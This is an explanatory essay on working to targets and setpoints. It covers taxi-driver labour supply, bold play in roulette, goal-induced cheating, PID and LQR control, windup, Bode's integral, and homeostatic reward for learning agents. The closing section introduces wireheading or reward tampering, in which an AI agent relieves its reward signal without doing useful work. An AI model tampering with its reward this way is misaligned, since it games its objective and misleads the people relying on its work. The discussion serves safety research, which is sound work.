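Rosenfeld and Kraus (2009), in *Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories*, looked for signs of the theory in computer programs written by students. In the first task, 41 students each wrote a program to buy a television. Prices across shops averaged 1,000, with a standard deviation of 200, and each visit to a shop cost 15. Under the stopping formula from the house sale, reversed for a buyer, the best strategy is to buy at the first price of 789 or less. Rosenfeld and Kraus told 14 students to make their programs perform as well as possible and 27 to copy what they would do themselves. Including the cost of visits, the first group's programs spent an average of 828 and the second group's 835, compared with 789 for the best strategy.

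Three judges then classified the programs. On average, they put about 6 in the group that used only a price threshold and 5 in the group that visited a fixed number of shops and bought the cheapest television. The other 30 combined the two rules. They bought at once if the price was low enough, and otherwise stopped after a certain number of shops and took the best price they had seen. Rosenfeld and Kraus count this lowering of standards as an element of aspiration adaptation theory. But Simon's simpler rule also lets the aspiration level fall after an unsuccessful search, so the television task gives little reason to prefer one theory over the other.

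In the second task, another 57 students wrote programs to set the price and quality of a monopolist's product over 50 periods. On average, the programs earned 68% of the best possible profit. The judges found elements of the theory in about 44 of them, or 77%, usually because the program searched for a good price before setting the quality. However, about half of those 44 searched for only one of the two values and set the other by a fixed formula, which Rosenfeld and Kraus label a trivial case. Without them, the share falls to about 39%. The judges also disagreed about how some programs worked. One counted 9 that searched for a price and then a quality, and another counted 23.

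Both tasks had a single score, total cost or total profit, so they could not test how people handle goals they can't compare. They do show that most students adjusted one thing at a time or settled for less after a while, even when a better strategy could be calculated and their grades depended on the result. Rosenfeld and Kraus (2011), in *Modeling Agents Based on Aspiration Adaptation Theory*, also studied negotiations over five or six issues and written strategies from people who did not have to program. They reported similar behaviour in both.

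## What goes wrong when people work to a target?

People working to a target can stop once they reach it, which may be a bad time to stop. Suppose a taxi driver wants to earn $240 a day. On a slow day she makes $20 an hour and works 12 hours. On a busy day she makes $30 an hour and goes home after 8. Over the two days she makes $480 in 20 hours. If she had worked 8 hours on the slow day and 12 on the busy one, she would have made $520 in the same 20 hours.

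Economists describe such behaviour with the wage elasticity of labour supply, the percentage change in hours worked when hourly earnings rise by 1%. A driver who always stops at T dollars works T/W hours, where W is her hourly earnings, so her elasticity is −1. Standard theory predicts a positive elasticity, because one good day barely changes her lifetime earnings and she should therefore work longer on days when driving pays well.

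### Do taxi drivers stop at a daily target?

*Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* (Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Richard Thaler, 1997) used three sets of handwritten trip sheets, covering 70 shifts by 13 drivers, 1,044 shifts by 484 drivers and 712 shifts by 712 drivers. Simple comparisons of hours and hourly earnings gave elasticities between −0.19 and −0.62.

Mistakes in recorded hours can make such comparisons produce a falsely negative elasticity. Hourly earnings are the day's income divided by hours, so recording too many hours makes hourly earnings look too low. If a driver earns $240 in 8 hours but the sheet shows 10, a normal day at $30 an hour looks like a long day at $24. To avoid this, Camerer and his colleagues predicted each driver's hourly earnings from what other drivers made on the same day. The elasticities in the two larger samples were then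 between −0.93 and −1.31, about what a daily target would produce. In the smallest sample the elasticity was close to zero.

Henry Farber looked instead at whether drivers kept working or ended their shift after each trip. Farber (2003; journal version 2005), in *Is Tomorrow Another Day?*, found that the hours a driver had already worked were the main predictor of stopping, and that income so far had a weak effect at best. But this sample was also small. Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, later calculated from Farber's results that the effect of earning 10% more on the chance of stopping after 8.5 hours could have been anywhere from a 2% decrease to a 4% increase.

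Much better data became available when New York required electronic trip records in its taxis. In *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, Farber (2014) used a random sample of 8,802 drivers, who worked just over five million shifts between 2009 and 2013. Again using other drivers' earnings to predict each driver's own, he found elasticities of about 0.37 for day shifts and 0.63 for night shifts. If drivers worked to daily targets, the night elasticity should have been the more negative of the two, because night drivers have more freedom to decide during a shift when to go home. New drivers' elasticity rose from about 0.3 in their second week to about 0.7 by their third year, which suggests that drivers learn to work longer when the pay is good.

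A driver with a target may not always stop at it. In the model that Farber tested, a dollar counts for more below the target than above it, because falling short feels like a loss. If pay is unusually low, the driver stops before reaching the target, and if it is unusually high, she keeps working past it. She stops exactly at the target only when pay is within a band around what she expected. If losses weigh 1.5 times as much as gains and the driver's elasticity would otherwise be 0.5, Farber's formulas put the band at about 6% below expected pay to 8% above. Average pay across the city fell inside that band on about nine days in ten, so target behaviour should have been easy to find. On the days when pay was closest to expectations, the elasticity was 0.38, lower than the 0.58 on other days but still positive.

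The paper's title refers to a popular use of the target theory. If rain brings more customers, drivers reach their targets sooner and go home, which would explain why taxis are hard to find then. Farber found about 7% fewer taxis on the road in rainy hours, but drivers earned no more per hour than in dry ones. Their cabs were occupied more of the time, but traffic was slower. Since rain didn't bring drivers to a target sooner, Farber suggested that some of them dislike driving in the rain.

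### A target that moves during the day

Farber (2015), the published version, added a model of the decision to stop and again found that income mattered little. Thakral and Tô recalculated those results and found a larger effect on day shifts than Farber's conclusion suggests. After 8.5 hours on a day shift, a driver who had earned 10% more was about 9% more likely to stop. For night shifts, the figure was under 1%.

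Thakral and Tô analysed more than 37,000 drivers in 2013 and let the effect of a dollar depend on when the driver earned it. Overall, 10% more income, or about $26, raised the chance of stopping after 8.5 hours by 3%, from a base of 13.2%. If the extra money came in the eighth hour, the chance rose by 10%. Extra money from the first four hours had little or no effect. A fixed daily target can't explain this, because a dollar counts the same towards a $240 target whenever the driver earns it.

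They suggest that drivers compare their income with a reference point that gradually adjusts to unexpected earnings. They estimate that about 40% of the adjustment happens within an hour and 90% within four. If a driver makes an unexpected $50 in the morning, her expectations have risen by $20 after one hour and by $45 after four, so by the evening she hardly feels ahead. If she makes the extra $50 just before the end of her shift, it still feels like a bonus, and she is more willing to go home.

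*Can income targeting be explained by dynamic sample selection?* (Bessone and Pugliese, 2021) offers an explanation that doesn't involve a target. Suppose two groups each have 100 workers, 50 of them tired. One group gets low pay in the morning and the other gets high pay. The tired workers in the low-paid group leave at noon, while the high pay keeps everyone in the other group working. In the afternoon, both groups get the same modest rate. The 50 tired workers in the high-paid group now leave, but nobody leaves the low-paid group because its tired workers have already gone. High morning earnings therefore seem to make people quit, although nobody was aiming for a particular sum.

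Bessone and Pugliese had data on 452 people in a data-entry job in Chennai, India, where the pay per item switched at random between high and low during the day. The usual method showed a strong tendency to quit after high earnings, mostly recent ones, as Thakral and Tô had found. The effect disappeared when Bessone and Pugliese corrected for who had already left. Their correction can't measure the effect of earnings in the most recent period, where Thakral and Tô found the strongest effect. But on days when workers got a bonus for staying until 5 p.m., so that few left early, high earnings didn't make them work less hard or take more breaks.

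Experiments that change people's pay at random avoid some of these problems. In *Labor Supply among Homeless Street-Paper Sellers* (Ekman, Jakobsson and Kotsadam, 2026), coin flips decided which of 109 sellers in Stockholm got an extra 10 kronor on top of the usual 40 for each copy sold by mobile payment. The sellers with the bonus sold more. When the researchers applied a method like that of the early taxi studies to the same sellers' earlier records, it gave a large negative elasticity, which wrongly suggested an income target. One weakness of the experiment is that the other sellers knew they would get the bonus with the next issue and may have saved their effort for it.

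To test the effect of a windfall, Andersen, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Understanding of Reference-Dependent Labour Supply*, had a buyer at an Indian market pay some betel-nut sellers 500 rupees for a pack that normally cost 17. This gave them about a week's earnings in one morning. These sellers went home no earlier than the others and haggled just as hard. The result is evidence against a fixed daily target, but it is consistent with a reference point that adapts within hours.

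There is now little support for the idea that most drivers aim for a fixed daily income and so work less when pay is better. Researchers still disagree about whether money already earned has a weaker effect on how long drivers work. Allon, Cohen and Sinchaisri (2023) found that American ride-hailing drivers worked longer when pay was higher but were more likely to stop as their earnings accumulated. *Taxi Drivers' Response to Cancellations and No-Shows* (2022) also supports income targets, based on drivers in Singapore who were unlucky enough to have passengers cancel or not show up.

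Even when people do have a daily target, it may help them. In *Daily Needs Income Targets and Labor Supply*, Dupas and Robinson studied 257 bicycle-taxi drivers in Kenya, many of whom treated the cash they needed that day as their target. Dupas and Robinson suggest that aiming to earn enough for the day keeps the drivers pedalling, because the work is exhausting and quitting early is tempting.

### Gambling when behind

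Someone who is short of a target may gamble even at bad odds, like the orchard robot that climbs a tall tree for its last four apples. An American roulette wheel has 38 pockets, 18 of them red, so a bet on red wins with probability 18/38 and loses about 5 cents per dollar on average. A player who wants as much money as possible should not bet. But suppose she has $10, needs $20 tonight, and has no use for anything less.

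If she bets everything on red, she has a 47.4% chance of success. She might instead bet $1 at a time until she has either $20 or nothing. Let s(i) be her chance of success when she has i dollars, with s(0) = 0 and s(20) = 1. The next bet takes her up or down by a dollar, so

s(i) = (18/38) · s(i + 1) + (20/38) · s(i − 1)

The solution is s(i) = (1 − rⁱ)/(1 − r²⁰), where r = 20/18 is the ratio of losing to winning chances. Starting from $10, this simplifies to 1/(1 + r¹⁰), or 25.9%, so the cautious-looking method nearly halves her chance.

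| Size of each bet | Chance of reaching $20 | Average number of bets | Average total staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 47.4% | 1 | $10 |
| $5 | 44.8% | 4 | $20 |
| $2 | 37.1% | 24 | $49 |
| $1 | 25.9% | 92 | $92 |

The casino takes the same average share of every dollar staked, and making small bets means staking far more dollars in total. In their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*, Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved more generally that, for even-money bets with unfavourable odds, no strategy gives a better chance of reaching the goal than bold play. Bold play means always betting everything, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less. With $15, for example, the player bets the $5 she needs. If she loses, she bets her remaining $10, so her overall chance of reaching the goal is about 72%.

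The advice reverses when the odds favour the player. If she won 20 times in 38, a single $10 bet would succeed 52.6% of the time and a series of $1 bets 74.1% of the time, because a small advantage builds up over many bets. So a target makes bold bets attractive mainly to people with poor prospects.

Some evidence suggests that companies behave like this. Avi Fiegenbaum and Howard Thomas (1988), in *Attitudes toward Risk and the Risk-Return Paradox*, treated the typical return on equity in an industry as the target for its firms. Among firms below the target, the less profitable ones had more variable returns, while among firms above it, the more profitable ones did. This pattern alone doesn't show that poor results lead to gambling, since a firm that gambles and loses also ends up with low and variable returns. Philip Bromiley (1991), in *Testing a Causal Model of Corporate Risk Taking and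 Performance*, therefore looked at the order of events, measuring risk by how much analysts disagreed about a firm's future profits. Poor performance came before greater risk, and greater risk came before further poor performance.

A firm that runs out of money goes bankrupt, so it has a reason to be more careful than the roulette player, who loses nothing she values by going from $10 to zero. James March and Zur Shapira argued in *Variable Risk Preferences and the Focus of Attention* (1992) that managers may focus either on their aspiration level or on the point at which the firm would fail, and that thinking about failure makes them cautious.

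### Cheating to report success

People who miss a target can also falsely claim to have reached it. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, gave 154 students seven rounds of a word game. In each one-minute round, students made as many words as they could from seven letters. One group was told only to do their best. A second group had a goal of nine words a round, which about one in ten people had reached in a pilot study. A third group had the same goal and could keep $2 for each round in which they met it.

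The students then checked their own work with a dictionary and ticked a box for each round to say whether they had made at least nine valid words. They put their anonymous workbooks and answer sheets in separate sealed boxes, and those in the paid group took their own winnings from an envelope of cash. They didn't know that one extra round had used different letters for each student, which let the researchers match each workbook to its answer sheet.

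Schweitzer and his colleagues counted how often each student claimed success in rounds where they had missed nine words. The table shows the averages.

| Instruction | Valid words per round | Share of missed rounds claimed as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 5.46 | 3% |
| Goal of nine words | 5.83 | 8% |
| Goal of nine words, with $2 for each success | 6.17 | 13% |

For the two goal groups together, the share was 11%. Most students reported most of their failures honestly, even when nobody seemed able to catch them. The differences in the number of valid words were small enough to be due to chance, so in this experiment the goal had a clearer effect on honesty than on output. Schweitzer and colleagues think the one-minute limit was too short for extra effort to show much.

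Cheating was particularly common among students who had just missed the goal. A student with eight words needed to invent only one, and Schweitzer and colleagues had expected a small lie to be easier to justify. They also expected a near miss to be harder to admit, because it is easy to imagine having succeeded. In the paid group, students who had just missed the goal also had more to gain from a small lie, since claiming one extra word earned $2 for a student with eight words but nothing for a student with five. Paying by the word would have removed the jump in pay at the goal, but it would also have given every student a reason to exaggerate.

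Company accounts show a similar pattern around profit thresholds. In *Earnings Management to Exceed Thresholds* (1999), François Degeorge, Jayendu Patel and Richard Zeckhauser found that unusually few American firms reported profits just below zero, and unusually many reported profits just above it. They found the same pattern around the previous year's profit and analysts' forecasts. A firm can also reach a threshold by postponing real spending, such as on research, so not all of this is false reporting.

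Money can't be the whole explanation, since students who had a goal but weren't paid for reaching it also cheated more than those told to do their best. *Motivated to disengage*, a later article on the psychology of high goals, also argues that the prospect of a reward is only part of the explanation. Repeated goals may matter too. Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers* reports on research that linked a series of high goals to mental exhaustion and then to unethical behaviour.

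### Are goals worth the trouble?

The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed nearly 400 studies in 1990 and concluded that people given specific, difficult goals generally do better than people told to do their best. This held for puzzles and for physical work such as welding. But goals didn't help people who never adopted them, and on some complex tasks goals discouraged experimentation. In negotiations, ambitious goals improved individual results but lowered the two sides' joint profit.

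Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009), in *Goals Gone Wild*, accepted that hundreds of studies had found that goals raise performance, but argued that researchers had overstated the benefits and neglected the harm. Locke and Latham replied the same year, in *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?*, that the critics relied on anecdotes about companies and gave too little weight to controlled studies. Farber's data later contradicted one of the critics' examples, which was that New York cabs are scarce in the rain because drivers stop work once they reach their daily target.

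The word-game experiment is harder to dismiss, because it was a controlled study and even the unpaid goal increased false claims. It doesn't contradict Locke and Latham's main finding, since a goal can raise both real output and the temptation to exaggerate it. But when people count their own results, some of the apparent improvement may be exaggeration. A manager who saw only the students' answer sheets would have credited the goal groups with successes they hadn't achieved.

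## How does a controller hold a setpoint, and what does that cost?

Holding a setpoint means correcting errors for as long as something keeps causing them. A taxi driver can go home after reaching a daily target, but a heater that has brought a room to 20°C has to keep running because the room keeps losing heat. Engineers make these corrections with feedback. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) describes the feedback loop as sensing, computation and actuation. A thermostat measures the temperature, subtracts it from the setpoint to get the error, and adjusts the heat supply based on that error. The heat changes the temperature, which the thermostat then measures again.

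The simplest rule is on-off control, which runs the heater at full power when the room is too cold and switches it off when the room is too warm. The temperature swings around the setpoint because even a tiny error turns the heater on at full power or off completely. Heat also keeps arriving after the heater goes off, so a good thermostat switches it off slightly early. Small swings don't matter much in a living room, but most industrial controllers avoid them by adjusting their response to the size of the error.

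### Present, past and future errors

The usual industrial rule adds three terms. If e(t) is the error at time t, the controller's output u(t) is

u(t) = kp · e(t) + ki · ∫₀ᵗ e(s) ds + kd · de/dt

The proportional term responds to the present error, the integral term to the sum of all errors so far, and the derivative term to how fast the error is changing. The designer chooses a constant, or gain, for each term (kp, ki and kd). Engineers call this PID control, after the initials of the terms. The book's second edition, by Åström and Murray (2020), cites a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills. The survey found that 97% of the controllers regulating a process used PID.

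To see what each term does, take a room that loses 100 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside, where it is 5°C. Suppose also that 100 watt-hours of heat warm the room by one degree. If the heater supplies u watts, the temperature T changes, in degrees per hour, at the rate

dT/dt = u/100 − (T − 5)

At 20°C the room loses 15 × 100 = 1,500 watts, so the heater has to supply 1,500 watts to keep it there.

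Proportional control alone can't do this. At 20°C the error is zero, so the heater supplies nothing and the room cools. It cools until the error is large enough to produce as much heat as the room is losing, which happens when

kp · e = 100 · (15 − e), so e = 1,500/(kp + 100)

| Proportional gain, kp (watts per degree) | Where the room settles | Remaining error | Heater power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 17.5°C | 2.5° | 1,250 W |
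| 1,400 | 19°C | 1° | 1,400 W |
| 2,900 | 19.5°C | 0.5° | 1,450 W |

A higher gain shrinks the error but never removes it. The owner could remove it by adding a constant 1,500 watts to the controller's output, and operators of early controllers made this kind of adjustment by hand. But the right constant changes with the weather. If the outside temperature falls to −5°C, the room needs 2,500 watts and the error returns.

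The integral term makes the adjustment automatically. While the room is too cold, the sum of past errors grows, and the heater's output grows with it. The output can level off only when the sum stops changing, which happens only when the error is zero. So if the temperature settles, it settles at exactly 20°C. Åström and Murray point out that this argument doesn't depend on how the room gains and loses heat, which is why integral control works even when the designer has only a rough idea of the system.

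With ki = 500 watts per degree-hour, for example, the integral term supplies the full 1,500 watts once the errors add up to 3 degree-hours, such as after three hours at one degree too cold. If it then gets ten degrees colder outside, the room dips below 20°C until another 2 degree-hours of error accumulate, then recovers. With a proportional gain of 500 and no integral term, the room would stay about 4 degrees too cold. Some methods of training language models use a similar loop to keep a measured quantity within a budget.

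The derivative and proportional terms together respond to a forecast of the error, made by extending its current trend in a straight line. With kp = 500 and kd = 50, the forecast looks 50/500 of an hour ahead, or six minutes. If the room is warming quickly, the heater eases off before the room reaches 20°C. But the derivative term also responds to random flickers in the reading. A reading that jumps by a tenth of a degree in one second is changing at 360 degrees an hour, and the derivative term would respond with 18,000 watts. Many designers therefore leave it out. In a survey of boilers and turbines in power plants in Guangdong, China, 94.4% of the controllers used only the proportional and integral terms, and 3.7% used all three.

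### Who decides how much power the heater uses?

Once the room has settled at 20°C, the heater uses 1,500 watts, or 36 kilowatt-hours a day. A larger heater would use the same amount. The table compares a maximizer, which makes the room as warm as it can, with a controller that has an integral term and a setpoint of 20°C.

| Most the heater can supply | Where the setpoint controller settles | Power it uses | Power the maximizer uses |
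|---|---|---|---|
| 500 W | 10°C | 500 W | 500 W |
| 1,000 W | 15°C | 1,000 W | 1,000 W |
| 1,500 W | 20°C | 1,500 W | 1,500 W |
| 3,000 W | 20°C | 1,500 W | 3,000 W |
| 10,000 W | 20°C | 1,500 W | 10,000 W |

The setpoint limits consumption only in the last two rows, because in the first two the heater can't reach it. With a 1,000-watt heater, the room stops warming at 15°C, where it loses exactly 1,000 watts, and the heater runs at full power for as long as the cold lasts. Nobody watching the heater could tell it from a maximizer, and it would use more power if more were available.

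Even when a setpoint is within reach, the amount of power or work needed to hold it depends on the disturbance. If the temperature outside drops to −20°C, holding the room at 20°C takes 4,000 watts. If someone leaves a window open and the room loses heat twice as fast, it takes 3,000 watts even at 5°C outside. Similarly, the orchard robot that keeps ten apples in the basket has to pick as many as the family eats. An owner who wants to cap the heating bill needs a limit on the heater's power as well as a setpoint, and has to accept that the room will sometimes be colder than 20°C.

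### Windup

The stalled heater also leads to a problem engineers call windup. At 15°C the error stays at 5 degrees, so with ki = 500 the integral term grows by 2,500 watts every hour. After a day, the controller's output is more than 60,000 watts, but the heater can supply only 1,000.

The accumulated integral term does no harm until conditions improve. Suppose that after a day the temperature outside rises to 15°C. The heater now needs only 500 watts to hold 20°C, but the controller's output signal still calls for tens of thousands, so the heater stays at full power and the room warms to almost 25°C. The error is now negative, so the integral term shrinks, but only by about 2,500 watts an hour. The room stays about 5 degrees too warm for roughly a day, while the integral term loses what it accumulated during the day the room was too cold.

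Cruise control can make a car overshoot its set speed. In a simulation by Åström and Murray, a car meets a hill so steep that the throttle opens fully. The car gets back to its set speed about 20 seconds after the hill begins, but the integral term keeps the throttle wide open, so the car overshoots and takes about 15 more seconds to settle.

The standard remedy is to adjust the integral term according to the power the heater actually delivers. The controller subtracts the commanded power from the delivered power, multiplies the difference by a constant and adds the result to the integral term's input. When the heater can deliver the commanded power, the difference is zero and the adjustment has no effect. When the heater is at its limit, the difference is negative and stops the term from growing. With a constant of 10 per hour, the stalled heater's commanded power would settle at 1,250 watts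 instead of continuing to rise. When the weather improved, the controller would start turning the heater down within about four minutes, and the room would reach 20°C without overshooting.

This fixes what happens after the cold spell. During it, the heater still runs at full power, because the error is still there.

### Putting a price on effort

Nothing so far makes the controller use power sparingly on its way to the setpoint. With a proportional gain of 500, a room that starts at 5°C gets 7,500 watts at once if the heater can supply that much. An instruction to get there as fast as possible is even more extreme. Murray (2010) shows in *Optimization-Based Control* that the fastest way to bring a linear system to a chosen state, when its input has limits, is to keep the input at one limit or the other the whole time. A heater with this instruction would warm the room at full power, whether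 that was 3,000 watts or 30,000.

The linear-quadratic regulator avoids this by charging for effort as well as error. Let e be the error and v the power above or below the 1,500 watts that hold the room at 20°C. The designer chooses two weights, q for error and r for effort, and looks for the rule that minimizes the total cost

J = ∫₀^∞ (q·e² + r·v²) dt

This is the squared-deviation score with a second squared term for effort, so the regulator is still optimizing something. For the room, the solution takes only a few lines. The error changes at the rate de/dt = −e − v/100. If the controller uses the rule v = k·e, the error shrinks exponentially from its starting value e₀:

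e(t) = e₀ · exp(−(1 + k/100)·t)

Putting this into the cost and integrating gives

J = e₀² · (q + r·k²) / (2·(1 + k/100))

A larger k makes the error disappear sooner, which increases the denominator, but it also takes more power, which increases the numerator. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives k² + 200k − q/r = 0, and the positive solution is

k = 100 · (√(1 + q/(10,000·r)) − 1)

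Murray's general derivation shows that no other rule, however complicated, has a lower cost. With several variables, the quadratic equation for k becomes the algebraic Riccati equation, a matrix equation that software solves numerically. Learning agents with a homeostatic reward have to find their rule by trial and error.

The designer can choose the ratio q/r more easily by deciding how many extra watts are as bad as one degree of error. That number equals √(q/r). The next table shows what happens when the room starts 5 degrees too cold.

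| Extra watts as bad as one degree | Best gain, k | Extra power at the start | Time to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41 | 207 W | 29 minutes |
| 500 | 410 | 2,050 W | 8 minutes |
| 1,000 | 905 | 4,525 W | 4 minutes |

As r approaches zero, k grows without limit. The theory therefore requires a positive penalty on effort.

In all three rows the heater ends up using 1,500 watts, because the penalty applies only to departures from that level. The designer could instead penalize all power use, which would make the best long-run temperature lower than 20°C. If using 500 watts is penalized as much as a one-degree error, the room settles about 0.6 degrees too cold and uses 1,442 watts, a saving of 4%. If using 100 watts is penalized that much, the room settles at 12.5°C and uses 750 watts, a saving of half. For a given penalty, the saving is a fixed percentage of the power the room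 would otherwise need, so power use still rises as the temperature outside falls, and the penalty sets no maximum.

A regulator designed this way also has no integral term unless the designer adds one. In Åström and Murray's example, a regulator is meant to hold a web server's processor at 57% of capacity by adjusting how long idle connections stay open and how many users can connect at once. When other programs on the machine add 30 percentage points to the load, the regulator removes only about 40% of the increase, and the processor stays about 20 points above its setpoint.

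### Wrong readings and late readings

A feedback controller corrects the measured temperature, which can be wrong. Suppose the thermometer hangs next to a cold window and reads 2 degrees too low. The integral term brings the reading to exactly 20°C, so the room is at 22°C and the heater uses 1,700 watts. Proportional control with a gain of 500 would pass on only five-sixths of the bias, so integral control removes errors more completely but also passes on more of the thermometer's bias. Åström and Murray show more generally that a good controller passes on slow measurement errors almost in full.

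A stuck thermometer is worse than a biased one. If it sticks at 15°C, the measured error stays at 5 degrees whatever the heater does, so the heater goes to full power and stays there. A 3,000-watt heater takes the room to 35°C, and a larger one makes it hotter. The heater is able to hold the room at the setpoint, but the controller again uses all the available power because nothing it does can change the reading.

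Late readings make the temperature oscillate. Suppose a change in the heater's output takes 12 minutes to show up at the thermometer. When the room reaches 20°C, the reading is still too low, so the heater keeps adding heat and the room overshoots. When the room later cools past 20°C, the reading is still too high, so the heater's output stays low for too long. A higher gain makes each late correction larger.

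The course notes *Delay and delay margin* analyze a system with the same equation as the room. Without a delay, any proportional gain is stable. With a delay equivalent to 12 minutes in the room, after scaling for the system's speed, the gain can be at most about 8.4, which for the room means 840 watts per degree. Above that, the swings grow until the heater is jumping between off and full power. The gains of 1,400 and 2,900 that brought the room to within a degree of its setpoint would therefore be unusable. At 840 watts per degree, proportional control leaves the room 1.6 degrees too cold, so closing the gap requires an integral term or a well-chosen constant. In another example from the notes, raising the gain tenfold cuts the delay that the system can tolerate from 3.5 seconds to 0.3.

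### Bode's integral

Even a stable loop with a perfect thermometer can't suppress every disturbance. Disturbances come at different frequencies. The weather changes over days, while people open doors every few minutes. For each frequency ω, let S(ω) be the size of a disturbance's effect with feedback divided by its size without feedback. If S is 0.2, feedback removes four-fifths of the effect. If S is 2, feedback doubles it. The engineer Hendrik Bode showed that for most stable systems

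∫₀^∞ ln S(ω) dω = 0

The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the formula means that the two areas cancel. A designer who suppresses some disturbances more strongly has to amplify others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing a waterbed down in one place raises it somewhere else.

In the heated room, with a proportional gain of 500 and a 12-minute delay, feedback reduces the effect of a daily temperature cycle to about a sixth. But a disturbance on a 50-minute cycle makes the temperature swing more than two and a half times as far as it would if the heater ran at constant power, because the delay makes the corrections push the temperature in the wrong direction.

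The formula has exceptions. Åström and Murray show that a system like the room, with proportional control and no delay, can reduce disturbances at every frequency. Frazzoli's *Bode Integral* (2011) gives a more general formula, under which the total for such systems is negative instead of zero. However, every real heating system has a delay, and *A sensitivity tradeoff for plants with time delay* (1987) proves that Bode's original formula applies to loops with a delay.

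Motors, computers and metal frames respond predictably only up to a certain frequency, so the amplification has to fit below that frequency and can't be spread thinly over an infinite range. Gunter Stein, who designed aircraft controls, made this point in a 1989 lecture called *Respect the Unstable*. In the printed version, Stein (2003) compares control design to digging a ditch, where all the dirt has to go somewhere nearby.

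### When the system runs away by itself

A room without heating cools to the outside temperature and stays there. Other systems, such as a broomstick balanced on a fingertip, move away from their setpoint faster and faster without correction. For these systems, the total in Bode's formula is positive, so amplification has to outweigh suppression. The faster the system moves away, the larger the total. Stein uses this to explain why people can balance a long stick but not a short one. A short stick falls faster, and human hands can correct movements only up to about two cycles a second.

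The X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings, was about as hard to balance as a one-foot stick. Several teams used automated tools to design its controls and found out late that the task was barely possible. Stein calculated from the speed of the instability and the limits of the hardware that any controller with the required performance would have to amplify disturbances at some frequencies by a factor of about 1.75. That was too much for the usual military safety margins, so the aircraft needed an exemption to fly. It then completed 374 test flights without an incident.

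Running out of power is also much more serious in an unstable system. Suppose a deviation x grows at a rate equal to its own size, and the controller can push back at a rate of at most 1. The controller can bring x back to zero only while x is below 1, because above 1 it grows whatever the controller does. The designer therefore needs enough capacity for the worst disturbance, even if the controller usually uses very little of it.

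Stein uses a fighter aircraft and a nuclear reactor to show what happens without enough capacity. A prototype of the Swedish Gripen crashed on landing in February 1989 after oscillations in which its control surfaces could not move as fast as the controller required. Engineers redesigned the controls, but another Gripen crashed for similar reasons in 1993.

Chernobyl's Unit 4 reactor was unstable at low power because more steam strengthened the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. On the night of the accident in 1986, the operators had pulled out all but six to eight of the control rods that slow the reaction, although the rules required at least 30, and had switched off automatic shutdown circuits. When steam built up, the power controller responded correctly and drove in all three banks of rods available to it at full speed. The rods moved too slowly and could absorb too few neutrons,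 and the reactor's power rose to an estimated 100 times its rated level.

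## Does a homeostatic reward keep a learning agent within bounds?

Engineers usually work out a controller's rule before they switch it on. An animal has to learn how to respond to hunger and cold, and a reinforcement learning robot also has to learn its rule. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) proposed a reward that teaches such a learner to hold its setpoints. They studied animal behaviour, but their formula also limits how much reward an agent can collect, and some AI researchers hope that such limits will keep artificial agents from going to extremes.

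### Reward for relieving a need

Keramati and Gutkin describe an animal's internal state by a list of variables hᵢ, such as temperature and blood sugar, each with a setpoint hᵢ*. The drive, D, measures how far the whole state is from the setpoints:

D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The constants n and m determine how sharply the drive rises as a variable moves away from its setpoint. The reward for an action is the fall in drive that follows it:

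rₜ = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁

The orchard robot has a setpoint of ten apples, and its drive is (10 − b)², where b is the number of apples in its basket. With six apples, the drive is 16. The seventh apple lowers it to 9 and earns 7 points, and the next three earn 5, 3 and 1. An eleventh raises the drive from 0 to 1, and the robot loses a point.

An agent that learns from such rewards can also act before a need arises, which a simple thermostat can't do. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin used as a test case, rats received a warning cue each day and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the rats learned to warm up at the cue, and the drop disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent with the homeostatic reward learned the same response, because warming up early kept it closer to its setpoint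 overall.

### Why the total has a cap

Over an episode of T steps, the rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

In this telescoping sum, every drive in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. The drive is never negative, so the total can't exceed D₀. A robot that starts with six apples can earn at most 16 points.

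The cap limits the robot's total points but not the number of apples it adds to the basket. If the family eats three apples, the drive rises from 0 to 9 and the robot loses 9 points, which it regains by replacing the apples. If this happens every day for a year, the robot will have put 1,099 apples in the basket and will still have 16 points.

The plain sum also ignores timing. A robot that leaves the basket empty all year and fills it in the last minute ends up with 16 points too. Discounting solves this problem. Keramati and Gutkin show that for any run that ends at the setpoint, the discounted return is

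G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The behaviour with the highest discounted reward is therefore also the one with the smallest discounted deviations. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount future rewards. With γ = 0.9, a robot that fills the basket at once earns 14.7 points, and one that first waits ten steps earns 5.1. The cap still holds, because the formula only subtracts from D₀.

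The cap disappears if the agent also gets a reward that doesn't depend on its needs. Keramati and Gutkin modeled overeating by adding a fixed bonus to each helping of very tasty food, and their simulated agent settled above its setpoint. If the orchard robot gets a bonus of 4 points for each apple it puts in the basket, it fills the basket to 12 apples. Each time the family eats an apple and the robot replaces it, the robot gains a net 4 points, so its total grows with the number of apples it replaces.

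A wrong estimate of relief can have the same effect. Keramati and Gutkin suppose that the brain uses taste to predict how much a food will lower the drive. Saccharin tastes as if it would lower the drive but doesn't, so an animal that doesn't correct its estimate gets the same reward from every sip.

### An agent that can reset its own needs

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether a capped reward is safe when an agent can relieve its needs without doing anything useful. Researchers call such behavior wireheading or reward tampering. Tom Everitt and colleagues distinguish between changing the rule that computes a reward and changing the information that rule uses. Metoyer's agents could change only the information.

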